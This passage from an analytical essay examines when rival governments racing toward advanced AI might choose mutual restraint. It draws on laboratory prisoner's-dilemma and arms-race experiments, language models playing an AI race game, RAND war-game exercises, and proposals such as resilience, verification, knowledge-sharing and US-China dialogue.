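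When the prize is far off, earnings along the way matter more, and safe behaviour usually spreads. Han and colleagues find cases where safe behaviour spreads even though everyone would be better off taking more risks.

Reciprocity does not help in a short race. Some developers in the race model play Tit for Tat, where cooperating means developing safely. Such a developer matches an unsafe rival's speed after one round, but it is already behind, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. The follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), confirms that adding this strategy does not make safe outcomes more likely. In the RAND model, by contrast, a country that responds one round late risks only that AGI arrives during that round.

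In the follow-up, safe developers can also slow an unsafe rival, but they slow themselves by the same amount. If this penalty stops both developers completely, safe developers who use it are risk dominant throughout the dilemma zone. An unsafe developer then gains nothing against a safe one, because neither finishes.

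## Whether governments would behave like laboratory subjects

The experiments show how people behave in a laboratory. Applying their results to two governments that think a decisive threshold is near requires five assumptions:

1. The governments are playing a game with the same structure.
2. They are about as unsure of each other as the subjects were.
3. Groups and officials decide much as individual students do.
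4. Large stakes do not change the pattern.
5. The pattern holds for players who have had no practice.

All five are at best partly true. Some of the differences would make governments more cooperative than students, and others less.

### The structure of the game

In the pooled experiments, the payoffs stayed fixed, each player chose between two actions, and each then saw exactly what the other had done. A government setting the pace of an AI programme has many options between full speed and a halt. It may not learn what its rival chose until months later. It can also bargain, recruit allies or sabotage the rival's project.

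A government may not control its own side's choices. Sarah Kreps points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that private companies lead much of the most advanced AI development. A company's timelines and incentives can differ from a government's, so its misstep could start an escalation that no government intended.

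Some of these differences fit easily into the condition. Slow detection makes each round longer, which lowers δ. Intermediate options let a government begin with a small act of restraint, which limits what it can lose before it sees a response. Bargaining and sabotage are harder to include because they add outcomes that the prisoner's dilemma does not have.

Governments may also have a different mix of motives from laboratory subjects. In a prisoner's dilemma, a defector both profits from a cooperator and avoids being exploited. A government might fear its rival without wanting to exploit it, so it matters whether fear alone is enough to make people attack.

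### Attacks that earn nothing

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) ran an experiment in which attacking brought no profit. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a student earned AU$1.70 to AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one weapon for AU$1.

A student could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more weapons, the victim lost all lottery earnings so far and 90% of any later ones, and could never strike back. If both had the same number, a strike did this damage to both. A striker with fewer weapons harmed only himself.

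Since a strike costs money and earns none, two students who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never arm or strike. A student who is unsure about the other has a reason to do both. If the lotteries pay about AU$2.50 a round, a strike costs its victim between AU$27 and AU$30, whenever it comes. A student who is ahead therefore benefits from paying AU$1.50 to disable the other if this removes a risk of more than about 5% of being struck later.

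| Version | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, weapons visible | 29 | 13 (45%) |
| Equal start, rival's weapons hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| One player starts half a weapon ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Same head start, plus trade | 26 | 7 (27%) |

When weapons were visible and both players started equal, peace usually depended on a costly arms race. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a weapon in every round, so a strike would have destroyed the attacker. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead. Nine of these leaders struck immediately and four struck later.

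A small lead was especially dangerous. Of the 21 strikes in the version with a head start, 15 came when the players were only half a weapon apart. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half weapons. The models of surprise attack also imply that a large imbalance can be safer than near equality. But players in the experiment chose how much to arm, so the peaceful ones may have behaved differently from the start.

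Trade gave the players something to lose. In each round, they could divide AU$7 if they agreed on a split, and a strike ended these negotiations for good. The share of pairs with a strike fell from 70% to 27%, but average spending on weapons did not fall.

Fear probably does not explain every strike. Three students in the first version struck in the last round, when they had no future earnings to protect, and Abbink and colleagues suggest they acted out of spite. A strike could also save money, since a player who disabled the other no longer needed to buy weapons at AU$1 a round. Even so, the experiment shows that people will attack when an attack brings no direct gain. In an earlier game by Abbink and de Haan, in which players could strike without first buying weapons, up to 80% of subjects struck.

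### What governments know about each other

Laboratory subjects know the payoffs exactly but almost nothing about their partners. Governments have studied each other for decades, but they can only guess what an advance in AI would be worth or how close a rival is to making it.

Kreps explains that those guesses are difficult because much of the progress in AI is hidden in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, whereas rivals could count nuclear missiles. A government might understand its rival's leaders very well and still not know whether they think they are about to win.

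Governments also lack the kind of evidence that Aoyagi and colleagues' subjects gained by playing several people from the same group. The United States and China can't learn what to expect from each other by dealing with a series of similar countries. Each could trust the other far too much or far too little, and may find out only after acting.

This weakens the case for using an even chance as the dividing line, but it does not change the required confidence, which depends only on the payoffs. If restraint requires 80% confidence, a government that is 90% sure its rival will hold back should do the same, even though restraint is not risk dominant. A government that sees only a 10% chance of its rival holding back should race, even if restraint requires just 20% confidence.

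### Groups and officials

Most subjects in these experiments decided alone, and there is good evidence that groups behave differently. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of individuals and groups in games that combine shared and conflicting interests. Groups generally competed more, which the paper attributes to greater fear and greed between groups than between individuals.

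The difference between teams and individuals may not last. Kagel and McGee (2016), in *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, found that two-person teams cooperated less than individuals at first but soon cooperated more. In their discussions, team members worked out what they could gain by cooperating and expected the other team to see it too. Cason and Mui (2019), in *Individual versus Group Choices of Repeated Game Strategies*, used a game with no known end in which choices were sometimes carried out wrongly. Groups and individuals cooperated at similar rates overall, and both chose Always Defect more often than any other strategy.

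Inexperienced groups are the closest match to governments facing a decisive threshold for the first time, and they are also the groups that seem to compete more than individuals do. In this respect, experiments with students may overstate how cooperative governments would be.

Being an official seems to matter less. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) pooled 162 pairs of results from experiments on both political elites and the public. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. His analysis does not focus on repeated games, so it supports using ordinary subjects in general more than it supports any particular cooperation rate.

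### Large stakes

Laboratory stakes are tiny compared with a nation's future. Students in the experiment by Abbink and colleagues earned an average of AU$31.50. In theory, the size of the stakes alone does not matter. The pooled data are consistent with this, but they cover only the narrow range of sums that experimenters can afford.

*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) examined cooperation over larger sums in the final round of the British television show *Golden Balls*, where two contestants each chose whether to split or steal a jackpot that averaged over $20,000. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. About 53% chose to split, so large sums did not eliminate cooperation. But a contestant whose opponent stole got nothing either way, so the sucker's loss was zero. We therefore cannot infer from the show how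 people behave when being the only one to cooperate would be ruinous.

A threat to national survival scales up the payoffs, but its main effect is to raise ℓ. The condition already accounts for ℓ, and a higher ℓ makes restraint harder.

The students in Duffy and colleagues' experiment often chose badly even though they knew how the computer would play. Officials with more time, expert staff and far more at stake would probably make fewer careless errors. Their behaviour might then follow the risk-dominance condition more closely than students' behaviour does, whether the condition favours restraint or racing.

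### Playing only once

The assumption about practice is the weakest of the five. In the pooled data, subjects playing their first repeated game cooperated about 19 percentage points more when cooperation was risk dominant than when it was not. By their 15th game, the gap was 43 points. Most of the gap therefore developed as subjects replayed the game with new partners, which governments cannot do.

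Mutual restraint requires both sides to cooperate, so the rates for pairs matter too. If partners choose independently, the first-game rates imply that both players open with cooperation in 29% of pairs where it is risk dominant and in 13% where it is not. In the 15th game, the figures are 40% and 4%. Risk dominance makes some difference to beginners, but many pairs of beginners don't both open with cooperation even when it is risk dominant, and a few do so when it isn't.

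Where cooperation was not risk dominant, beginners cooperated more than experienced subjects, who had learned that it usually failed. Two inexperienced governments might therefore have a better chance of restraint below the risk-dominance threshold than the later laboratory games suggest, and a somewhat worse chance above it.

#### Whether history is a substitute

Rival governments have a long shared history, which could serve as practice if lessons from one dispute carry over to another. The laboratory evidence on this is mixed. Experiments by Duffy and Fehr and by Boczoń and colleagues made cooperation harder partway through a session. Some cooperation survived at first but faded as subjects gained experience.

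That early period hardly matters in a laboratory session, because subjects have many more games to learn from. But it could make up most of a race to a decisive threshold, so habits of cooperation that would eventually disappear in an experiment might last until the race between governments is over.

Habits of suspicion could last just as long, although Duffy and Fehr rarely saw defection carry over. A government that remembers a rival's broken promises may start with less confidence in that rival than a student has in a stranger, because its doubt is based on evidence about a particular opponent.

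The value of a rival's past conduct as evidence depends on how closely the new situation resembles the old ones. A rival that kept a fishing agreement or a trade deal has shown how it behaves when cheating is sure to be punished, but not what it would do if winning once could put it beyond punishment.

#### Whether talking is a substitute

Governments can also talk to each other, which most subjects in the pooled experiments could not do. Messages greatly increased cooperation in Boczoń and colleagues' groups of four and roughly halved early fighting in the experiment on preventive war.

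These results are better evidence about reaching agreement than about keeping it when the stakes rise. Players' promises in the preventive-war experiment had no measurable effect. As in Aumann's argument about the stag hunt, even a government that planned to race would have a reason to promise restraint.

Governments may not use the chance to talk. In August, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States create diplomatic channels with China on AI, including the possible arrival of AGI. The same list recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop Chinese development. A Chinese official who read both recommendations could reasonably be unsure which one reflected American intentions.

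### An AI race with one attempt

One experiment comes closer to a government's position because each person played only one race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in that round, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they were level.

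At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. Losers faced no such risk, and a setback did not harm the rival.

#### The two planned tests

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. One was that people would choose safe development more often with a 90% risk cap than with a 60% cap. In the main analysis they did not, and unsafe choices averaged 55.8% with the 60% cap and 56.4% with the 90% cap.

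The other prediction was that people's attitudes to risk would affect whether they chose unsafe development. Each participant had first chosen one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a chance of winning either very little or a lot. The gamble they chose did not predict unsafe development, so the results supported neither prediction.

The researchers added the version with a 10% cap after seeing that behaviour differed from their model. Unsafe choices averaged 64.0% in that version, significantly more than in the others in a simple comparison, but the difference was not significant after controlling for players' characteristics and the course of the race. The share of South African participants also varied, from 69% with the 10% cap to 23% with the 60% cap and 43% with the 90% cap.

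#### What the required confidence would have been

The lack of difference between the 60% and 90% caps is more surprising when compared with the payoffs. Suppose each player must choose at the start between always being safe and always being unsafe. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so two safe players each expect 9 + 50 = 59 units. An unsafe player facing a safe one expects 9 × 2.4 + 100 = 121.6 units before allowing for a setback. These calculations are not in the paper:

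| Risk cap | Safe, rival safe | Unsafe, rival safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival unsafe | Required confidence | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Safety never pays | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 68% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3% | 56.4% |

Raising the cap from 60% to 90% reduces the required confidence from 68% to 3%, yet people chose unsafe development about equally often under both caps. Fernández Domingos and Han also added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one beginning safely and the other unsafely. Even then, the strategy that begins safely was part of an equilibrium only with the 90% cap.

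A very large change in the condition made no visible difference among people who played a race once. This is the most direct evidence against assuming that governments would follow the condition without practice. But the game was short and played for small sums, and many participants may not have worked through its risk formula, so the result does not show that careful officials would ignore the same change.

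#### What seemed to matter instead

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices made from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rival's last move. If a player who had just been safe would otherwise have had a 50% chance of being unsafe next, that chance rose to about 65% when the rival had just been unsafe, according to their fullest analysis.

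The estimate depends on the method. If the analysis allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout the race, for reasons unrelated to responding to each other, the same 50% chance rises only to about 57%, and the effect is not quite statistically significant.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for each player's opening move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it did not. Among players who had just been unsafe while their rival was safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

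People who opened with unsafe development tended to choose it more often later. Together with how participants responded to rivals, this suggests that an early reckless move could start a sequence of unsafe choices that neither side had planned. The researchers warn that their analysis does not establish causes, because each choice depends on everything before it.

### Language models in the same race

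If people cannot practise a race between governments, AI systems could play it thousands of times instead. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, tested how well this works by giving the same race to seven language models.

Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that average but still did not behave much like people. When the researchers sorted races into 11 common patterns, people produced all 11, while 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's races fit none of them.

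Some models responded to the risk cap more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 almost always acted unsafely when the cap was low and almost never did when it was high. Its behavior was closer than people's to what the payoffs imply, so a simulation with such a model could make governments look more responsive to danger than they would be.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could follow the game. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. They did not test the seven models in the main comparison this way, so the result is a reason for caution about the method but only limited evidence about the strongest systems.

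In models tested with a full range of character descriptions, describing the player as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious raised the rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to unsafe choices. A government that simulated its rival by giving a model such a description would mostly learn the effects of the description it chose.

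### What role-play with officials can show

Role-play exercises have the advantage of using people who might make such decisions. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies racing to develop advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The game's developers also report that companies often stress safety to governments while giving it low priority internally.

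RAND runs exercises in which participants act as senior American officials advising the president. In *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), six groups received intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

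This fits the idea that believing in a decisive threshold makes restraint harder. It does not show that the belief caused the aggression, because Predd and colleagues did not assign beliefs at random. People who already favoured confronting China might also have been more inclined to believe that AGI would be decisive.

A second RAND report with the same main title (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which four groups responded to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, without knowing who was responsible. Participants said a Chinese attack would be an act of war and require an assertive response, but if a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to contain it. They regarded the two responses as incompatible, and uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action.

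The same officials might therefore cooperate with China or mobilise against it, depending on what they believed had happened. This supports the view that doubt matters in general, but the exercise cannot show how confident officials would need to be before holding back. Its outcomes had no assigned payoffs, and no Chinese team made its own choices, so participants could not test whether an opponent would show restraint.

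The participants were also not a sample of national leaders. Of the 50 people in the four groups that Smith and colleagues describe, seven were current or former senior officials of the rank the exercise portrayed, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each exercise lasted two hours.

Such exercises are better suited to finding gaps in a government's plans than to predicting its decisions. Girven, writing about 52 runs of RAND's nine scenarios, describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises may also be the closest officials come to practising. But laboratory subjects learned from the payoffs of repeated encounters with real opponents, and officials cannot learn the same lesson from a discussion among colleagues on one side.

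### Restraint under nuclear weapons and the case for speed

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other for decades and never fought a nuclear war, which is an obvious objection to predicting that fear will lead to conflict. But much of that peace is compatible with risk dominance, because weapons that can survive a first strike reduce the incentive to pre-empt.

The earlier years are a better test because governments then had more reason to fear being disarmed. Abbink and colleagues associate secure retaliation with the arrival of submarine-based missiles. Before then, Kreps describes repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, yet the rivals avoided nuclear war. We cannot tell from one rivalry how often such restraint would succeed, but it shows that governments can hold back in conditions where many students would strike.

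The United States and the Soviet Union did not hold back from building nuclear weapons. According to Abbink and colleagues, they had more than 60,000 warheads between them at the peak in 1986. Their example therefore gives more reason to hope that governments would refrain from attacking each other's AI projects than that they would slow down their own. With AI, building might itself be the dangerous stage, if a sufficiently advanced system could escape control before anyone decided to use it as a weapon.

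James Fearon, in the same volume as Kreps, expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. A disarming strike would be extremely complicated, nobody could test it realistically, and the defender could respond with decoys, isolated computer systems and other ways of delivering weapons. If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion. The sucker's loss, which a government suffers when it holds back and its rival doesn't, would be much smaller than a government expecting total defeat would assume. A government would therefore need less confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back itself.

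Kreps goes further, arguing that faster AGI development could make relations between rivals more stable. She considers the period before AGI arrives the most dangerous, when governments cannot tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend. Shortening that period would leave less time for mistakes. AGI might then help leaders predict how rivals would interpret their actions, especially if both sides used similar simulations.

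Her argument depends on speed, but it also assumes that governments and companies can see enough of each other's progress, through published test results or the amount of computing power in use, to keep their expectations realistic. Information that both sides know they share could reduce the doubts caused by private estimates. Without such openness, speed would raise the chance that the race ends before a government can respond to its rival, so each government would need more confidence in the other before cooperating.

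Openness also faces the problem it is supposed to solve. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress while its rival stays secret could put itself at a disadvantage, which she calls a prisoner's dilemma. She suggests that governments could open up in small, verifiable steps.

Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself is the danger. He says companies once held some models back for many months but now often allow only days or weeks for outside testing, partly because of competition. The two also disagree about timing. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage's forecast is closer, little of the ambiguous period is left for faster development to shorten.

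Karl Mueller, also writing in the volume, points out that a government's decision depends on what its leaders believe AGI can do, even if they are wrong. This complicates every reassuring argument about AGI. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, a government that does not believe him might attack to prevent a defeat that would not have happened.

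## Measures that would lower the confidence each side needs

A government should hold back when its confidence that its rival will do the same exceeds the level restraint requires. Most proposals for calming a race to advanced AI would lower that required level by protecting a country that falls behind (reducing ℓ), shrinking the advantage of moving first (reducing g), or giving each side more chances to respond to the other (raising δ). Talks between governments mainly change how confident each side is.

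In the last stage of the invented approach to a decisive threshold, g was 2, ℓ was 8 and δ was 0.8, and restraint required 80% confidence. This table changes one number at a time:

| Change | Equilibrium threshold for δ | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 80% |
| ℓ falls from 8 to 4 | 0.67 | 67% |
| ℓ falls from 8 to 2 | 0.67 | 50% |
| g falls from 2 to 1 | 0.50 | 73% |
| δ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.67 | 53% |

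Cutting ℓ leaves the equilibrium threshold at 0.67 but still helps a government that doubts its rival. If a government is 60% sure that its rival will hold back, then by holding back itself it gains 2 with probability 0.6 and loses ℓ = 8 with probability 0.4, an average loss of 2. If ℓ falls to 2, it gains 0.4 on average by holding back, even though it is still only 60% sure of its rival.

With these numbers, removing the temptation gain completely would lower the required confidence only to 67%, no more than halving ℓ would. Cutting ℓ to 2 and raising δ to 0.9 would together lower it to 22%, still above the 14% that marked the laboratory games with high cooperation.

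### Protecting a country that falls behind

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, address the danger that states will race all-out to AGI because they expect the first to reach it to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course progress takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. It draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

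A resilience strategy would mainly reduce ℓ, because a country that could survive its rival's breakthrough would lose less by being second. It would also reduce the rival's g, since overtaking a country is worth less if that country remains hard to dominate. A government can begin alone, without a treaty or trust in its rival. Mazarr's alternative to threats of preventive attack also includes resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance.

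Resilience against accidents has a less certain effect. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes AI competition as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that manages those risks well can come out ahead without always having the most advanced system, so it has less reason to fear a rival's lead. But resilience also makes racing less dangerous, and the shared danger is part of what makes restraint worthwhile.

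RAND's model of the race to AGI can be used to separate these effects. The required confidence in that model is d/c, where d is the expected gain from accelerating and c is the shared cost of a dangerous race. With the winner's payoff at 100, the loser's at 20 and c at 40, it was 40%. If resilience raised the loser's payoff to 60, d would fall from 16 to 8 and the required confidence to 20%. If the same programme also halved the expected cost of a catastrophe, c would fall to 20 and the required confidence would return to 40%, leaving the country safer in a race but no more inclined to avoid one than before the programme.

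Backup networks and defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, like missile defence, can also shield an aggressor from retaliation. A rival that saw a country building them would have to consider whether they would make it safer for that country to move first.

### Help that depends on who attacked first

A defensive alliance can avoid this problem if the ally joins the war only when its partner is attacked first. When Chassang and Padró i Miquel added such an ally to their model of surprise attack, the rest of the war became better for the victim and worse for the attacker.

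In the earlier example in which peace failed, each country's payoff was 10 from lasting peace, 8 from striking first, 3 from a simultaneous attack and −1 from suffering a surprise attack. Suppose one country now gains an ally whose help raises its own payoff by 3 and lowers its rival's by 3. As with other unequal rivals, peace survives if each country would lose by attacking a peaceful rival and the product of those two losses exceeds the product of their pre-emptive incentives.

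| | No ally | Ally helps only a victim | Ally helps in any war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected country's loss from attacking a peaceful rival | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Protected country's pre-emptive incentive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Rival's loss from attacking a peaceful country | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Rival's pre-emptive incentive | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Does peace survive? | No | Yes | No |

With an ally that helps only the victim of an attack, the products are 10 and 4, so peace survives. An ally that helps in any war gives the protected country 11 for striking first, which is more than it would get from lasting peace. Such an ally doesn't reduce either side's incentive to pre-empt, because for each side it changes the payoff from every kind of war by the same amount.

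If both sides had full common knowledge, the alliance that helps only a victim would not change whether peace was an equilibrium. The protected country would be just as tempted to attack as before, and that temptation would still set the limit. Like cutting ℓ, the alliance helps only when the two sides have doubts about each other.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel give NATO as an example of a defensive alliance, but they warn that the argument works only if outsiders can tell who attacked first. Otherwise, the alliance may be no better than a shield. This would be a serious difficulty in a race to AGI, because an ally that promised to support whichever country kept to a pause would have to find out who had broken it, perhaps by examining secret projects or an untraced cyberattack.

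### Stopping a conflict after it starts

Outsiders can also promise to end a war and impose a settlement. If they could do so immediately, nobody would gain by attacking. Chassang and Padro i Miquel found that under common knowledge, a promise of delayed intervention always makes peace harder to sustain, because the prospect of a long and painful war deters attackers. Outsiders who could not intervene immediately would therefore do best to promise never to intervene.

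Fear of a surprise attack can reverse this result. Suppose a settlement would give each side 1 per period. If the war instead continued into a later period, a side that had attacked first would get 0.5 in that period, its victim would get −2, and two sides that had attacked simultaneously would each get 0. Ending the war before that period gives the first attacker an extra 0.5, which makes attacking more tempting. It also removes the gap of 2 between attacking simultaneously and being caught by surprise, which reduces the incentive to pre-empt. The second effect is larger, so the promise to intervene helps peace. If the victim had recovered enough to get −0.2, the gap would be only 0.2 and the promise would make peace harder to keep.

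Intervention therefore suits conflicts in which the victim's position keeps getting worse. A race in which the winner's advantage lasts seems to be one. But the outsider would have to be strong enough to impose terms on the winner, which a decisive advantage would rule out, so it would have to intervene before the threshold.

### Finding out sooner

Verification means checking that a rival is keeping an agreement. Early detection means noticing a breach before it produces a large lead, and governments can attempt it with or without an agreement. Both shorten the time a country can accelerate before its rival responds, which reduces g and ℓ and makes it more likely that a response will still be possible.

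In the repeated version of the RAND model, a faster response lowers the required confidence. The required confidence is d/c multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives before the rival can respond. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is 3% a month, d is 16 and c is 20. If a country needs a year to detect and answer its rival's acceleration, the required confidence is about 24%. It falls to 7% if the country needs three months, and to about 2% if it needs one month. These figures hold only if acceleration doesn't make AGI arrive sooner. If it does, the benefit of early detection could be larger or smaller.

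Faster detection is less useful if it produces false alarms. In the last stage of the invented approach, δ was 0.8. If a false alarm ended restraint after one round in 20, the chance of another cooperative round would fall to 0.76 and the required confidence would rise from 80% to 87%. Schelling's warning systems had the same weakness. Inspectors who could settle a suspicion before either government reacted would prevent some of these breakdowns, which is an advantage of agreed verification over spying.

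Governments might also want to assess how much an advance matters. Participants in the RAND exercise that Predd and colleagues describe wanted the United States to be able to determine quickly whether AGI would bring a durable first-mover advantage. Evidence that it would not could calm both sides, especially if both saw it. Evidence of a durable advantage would raise g and ℓ, and the government that found it might race sooner.

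### Trading knowledge for restraint

In a draft paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain in which the leader of a technology race shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shares much of the technical knowledge. Stafford and Trager count about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons but only nine that have, though they acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies also helped keep the number low.

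Paying the laggard to stay out of the race would be simpler than sharing knowledge, but neither side could rely on the deal. A laggard that received a single payment could take the money and resume racing. A leader that paid in instalments would eventually be too far ahead to catch, and would then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses at the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

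The size of the gap between the leader and a laggard matters. When near-term advances in AI bring small benefits, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When those benefits are larger and the stakes of winning are high, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. In some cases the gap must be neither too large nor too small.

Stafford and Trager show that the bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. Cheating may be less attractive than it appears, partly because a leader usually has to keep a discovery out of its commercial products to hide it. They leave open how to measure what each side owes, but suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

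Sharing knowledge reduces the laggard's loss from holding back and preserves its ability to respond. But it may increase the leader's loss from being betrayed, since a laggard that accepted the knowledge and then raced would start from closer behind. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly worry that civilian assistance helped spread weapons technology. Stafford and Trager establish when the bargain can be an equilibrium, but not how confident a nervous leader would have to be before making the first disclosure.

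### Talking before the game

Restraint can also become more likely without better payoffs. Andres tested whether conversation could raise confidence while the payoffs stayed the same. He had 132 students at the University of Potsdam play five repeated games, each with a different partner. In half of the treatments, partners could chat freely in writing for 60 seconds before each game. They couldn't chat once play began, so nobody could apologise for a defection and renegotiate.

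The continuation probability was 0.75 and the temptation gain was 1, so cooperation was an equilibrium whether the sucker's loss was 1 or 8. With a loss of 8, cooperation required 80% confidence that the other side would cooperate, the same level as in the last stage of the hypothetical approach to a decisive threshold.

| Sucker's loss | Chat | Required confidence | Cooperation, first game | Cooperation, fifth game | Average, all five games |
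|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 33% | 53% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | Yes | 33% | 90% | 100% | 97% |
| 8 | No | 80% | 36% | 19% | 22% |
| 8 | Yes | 80% | 87% | 70% | 78% |

These are first-round choices, but the results over all rounds were similar. When students could chat, the estimated share who always defected also fell, from 37% to zero in the easier game and from 79% to 13% in the harder one.

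In the harder game with chat, more than three quarters of students cooperated even though cooperation was not risk dominant, so risk dominance failed as a yes-or-no test. The size of the sucker's loss still mattered. Once students had some experience, those who could chat cooperated less when the loss was 8, and the difference was statistically significant in the fifth game. The equilibrium condition predicts no such difference. Andres's suggestion that people who have talked are about 90% sure the other will cooperate fits the results better, since it makes cooperation worthwhile in both games but more fragile when the loss is 8.

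Cooperation lasted through all five games when the loss was small but fell from 87% to 70% when it was large, even though partners talked before every game. Each chat treatment had only 30 students, so the size of that decline is uncertain, and five games are too few to show where it would have stopped.

The students' beliefs moved with their behaviour. In the harder game with chat, their average estimate of the chance that a partner would cooperate fell from 85% in the first game to 69% in the last, close to the true rates. The students mostly believed promises to cooperate, and were mostly right to, despite Aumann's argument that such promises reveal nothing. An analysis of the chats found that some pairs talked almost entirely about choosing the cooperative action, while others also discussed defection, using words such as "risk" and "trust". In later games, the pairs who discussed defection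 were less confident and cooperated less.

Communication can help players choose restraint when restraint is already one of the equilibria, but it can't remove the gain from defecting. Andres notes that when Boczoń and colleagues changed the game so that defection was the only equilibrium, the benefit of communication faded.

Governments would probably gain less from a short conversation than these students did. The students acted right after they chatted, but an official who hears a promise of restraint must consider whether it will also bind the rival's companies and later leaders.

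### Contacts between the United States and China

During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November.

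In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Donald Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

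Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

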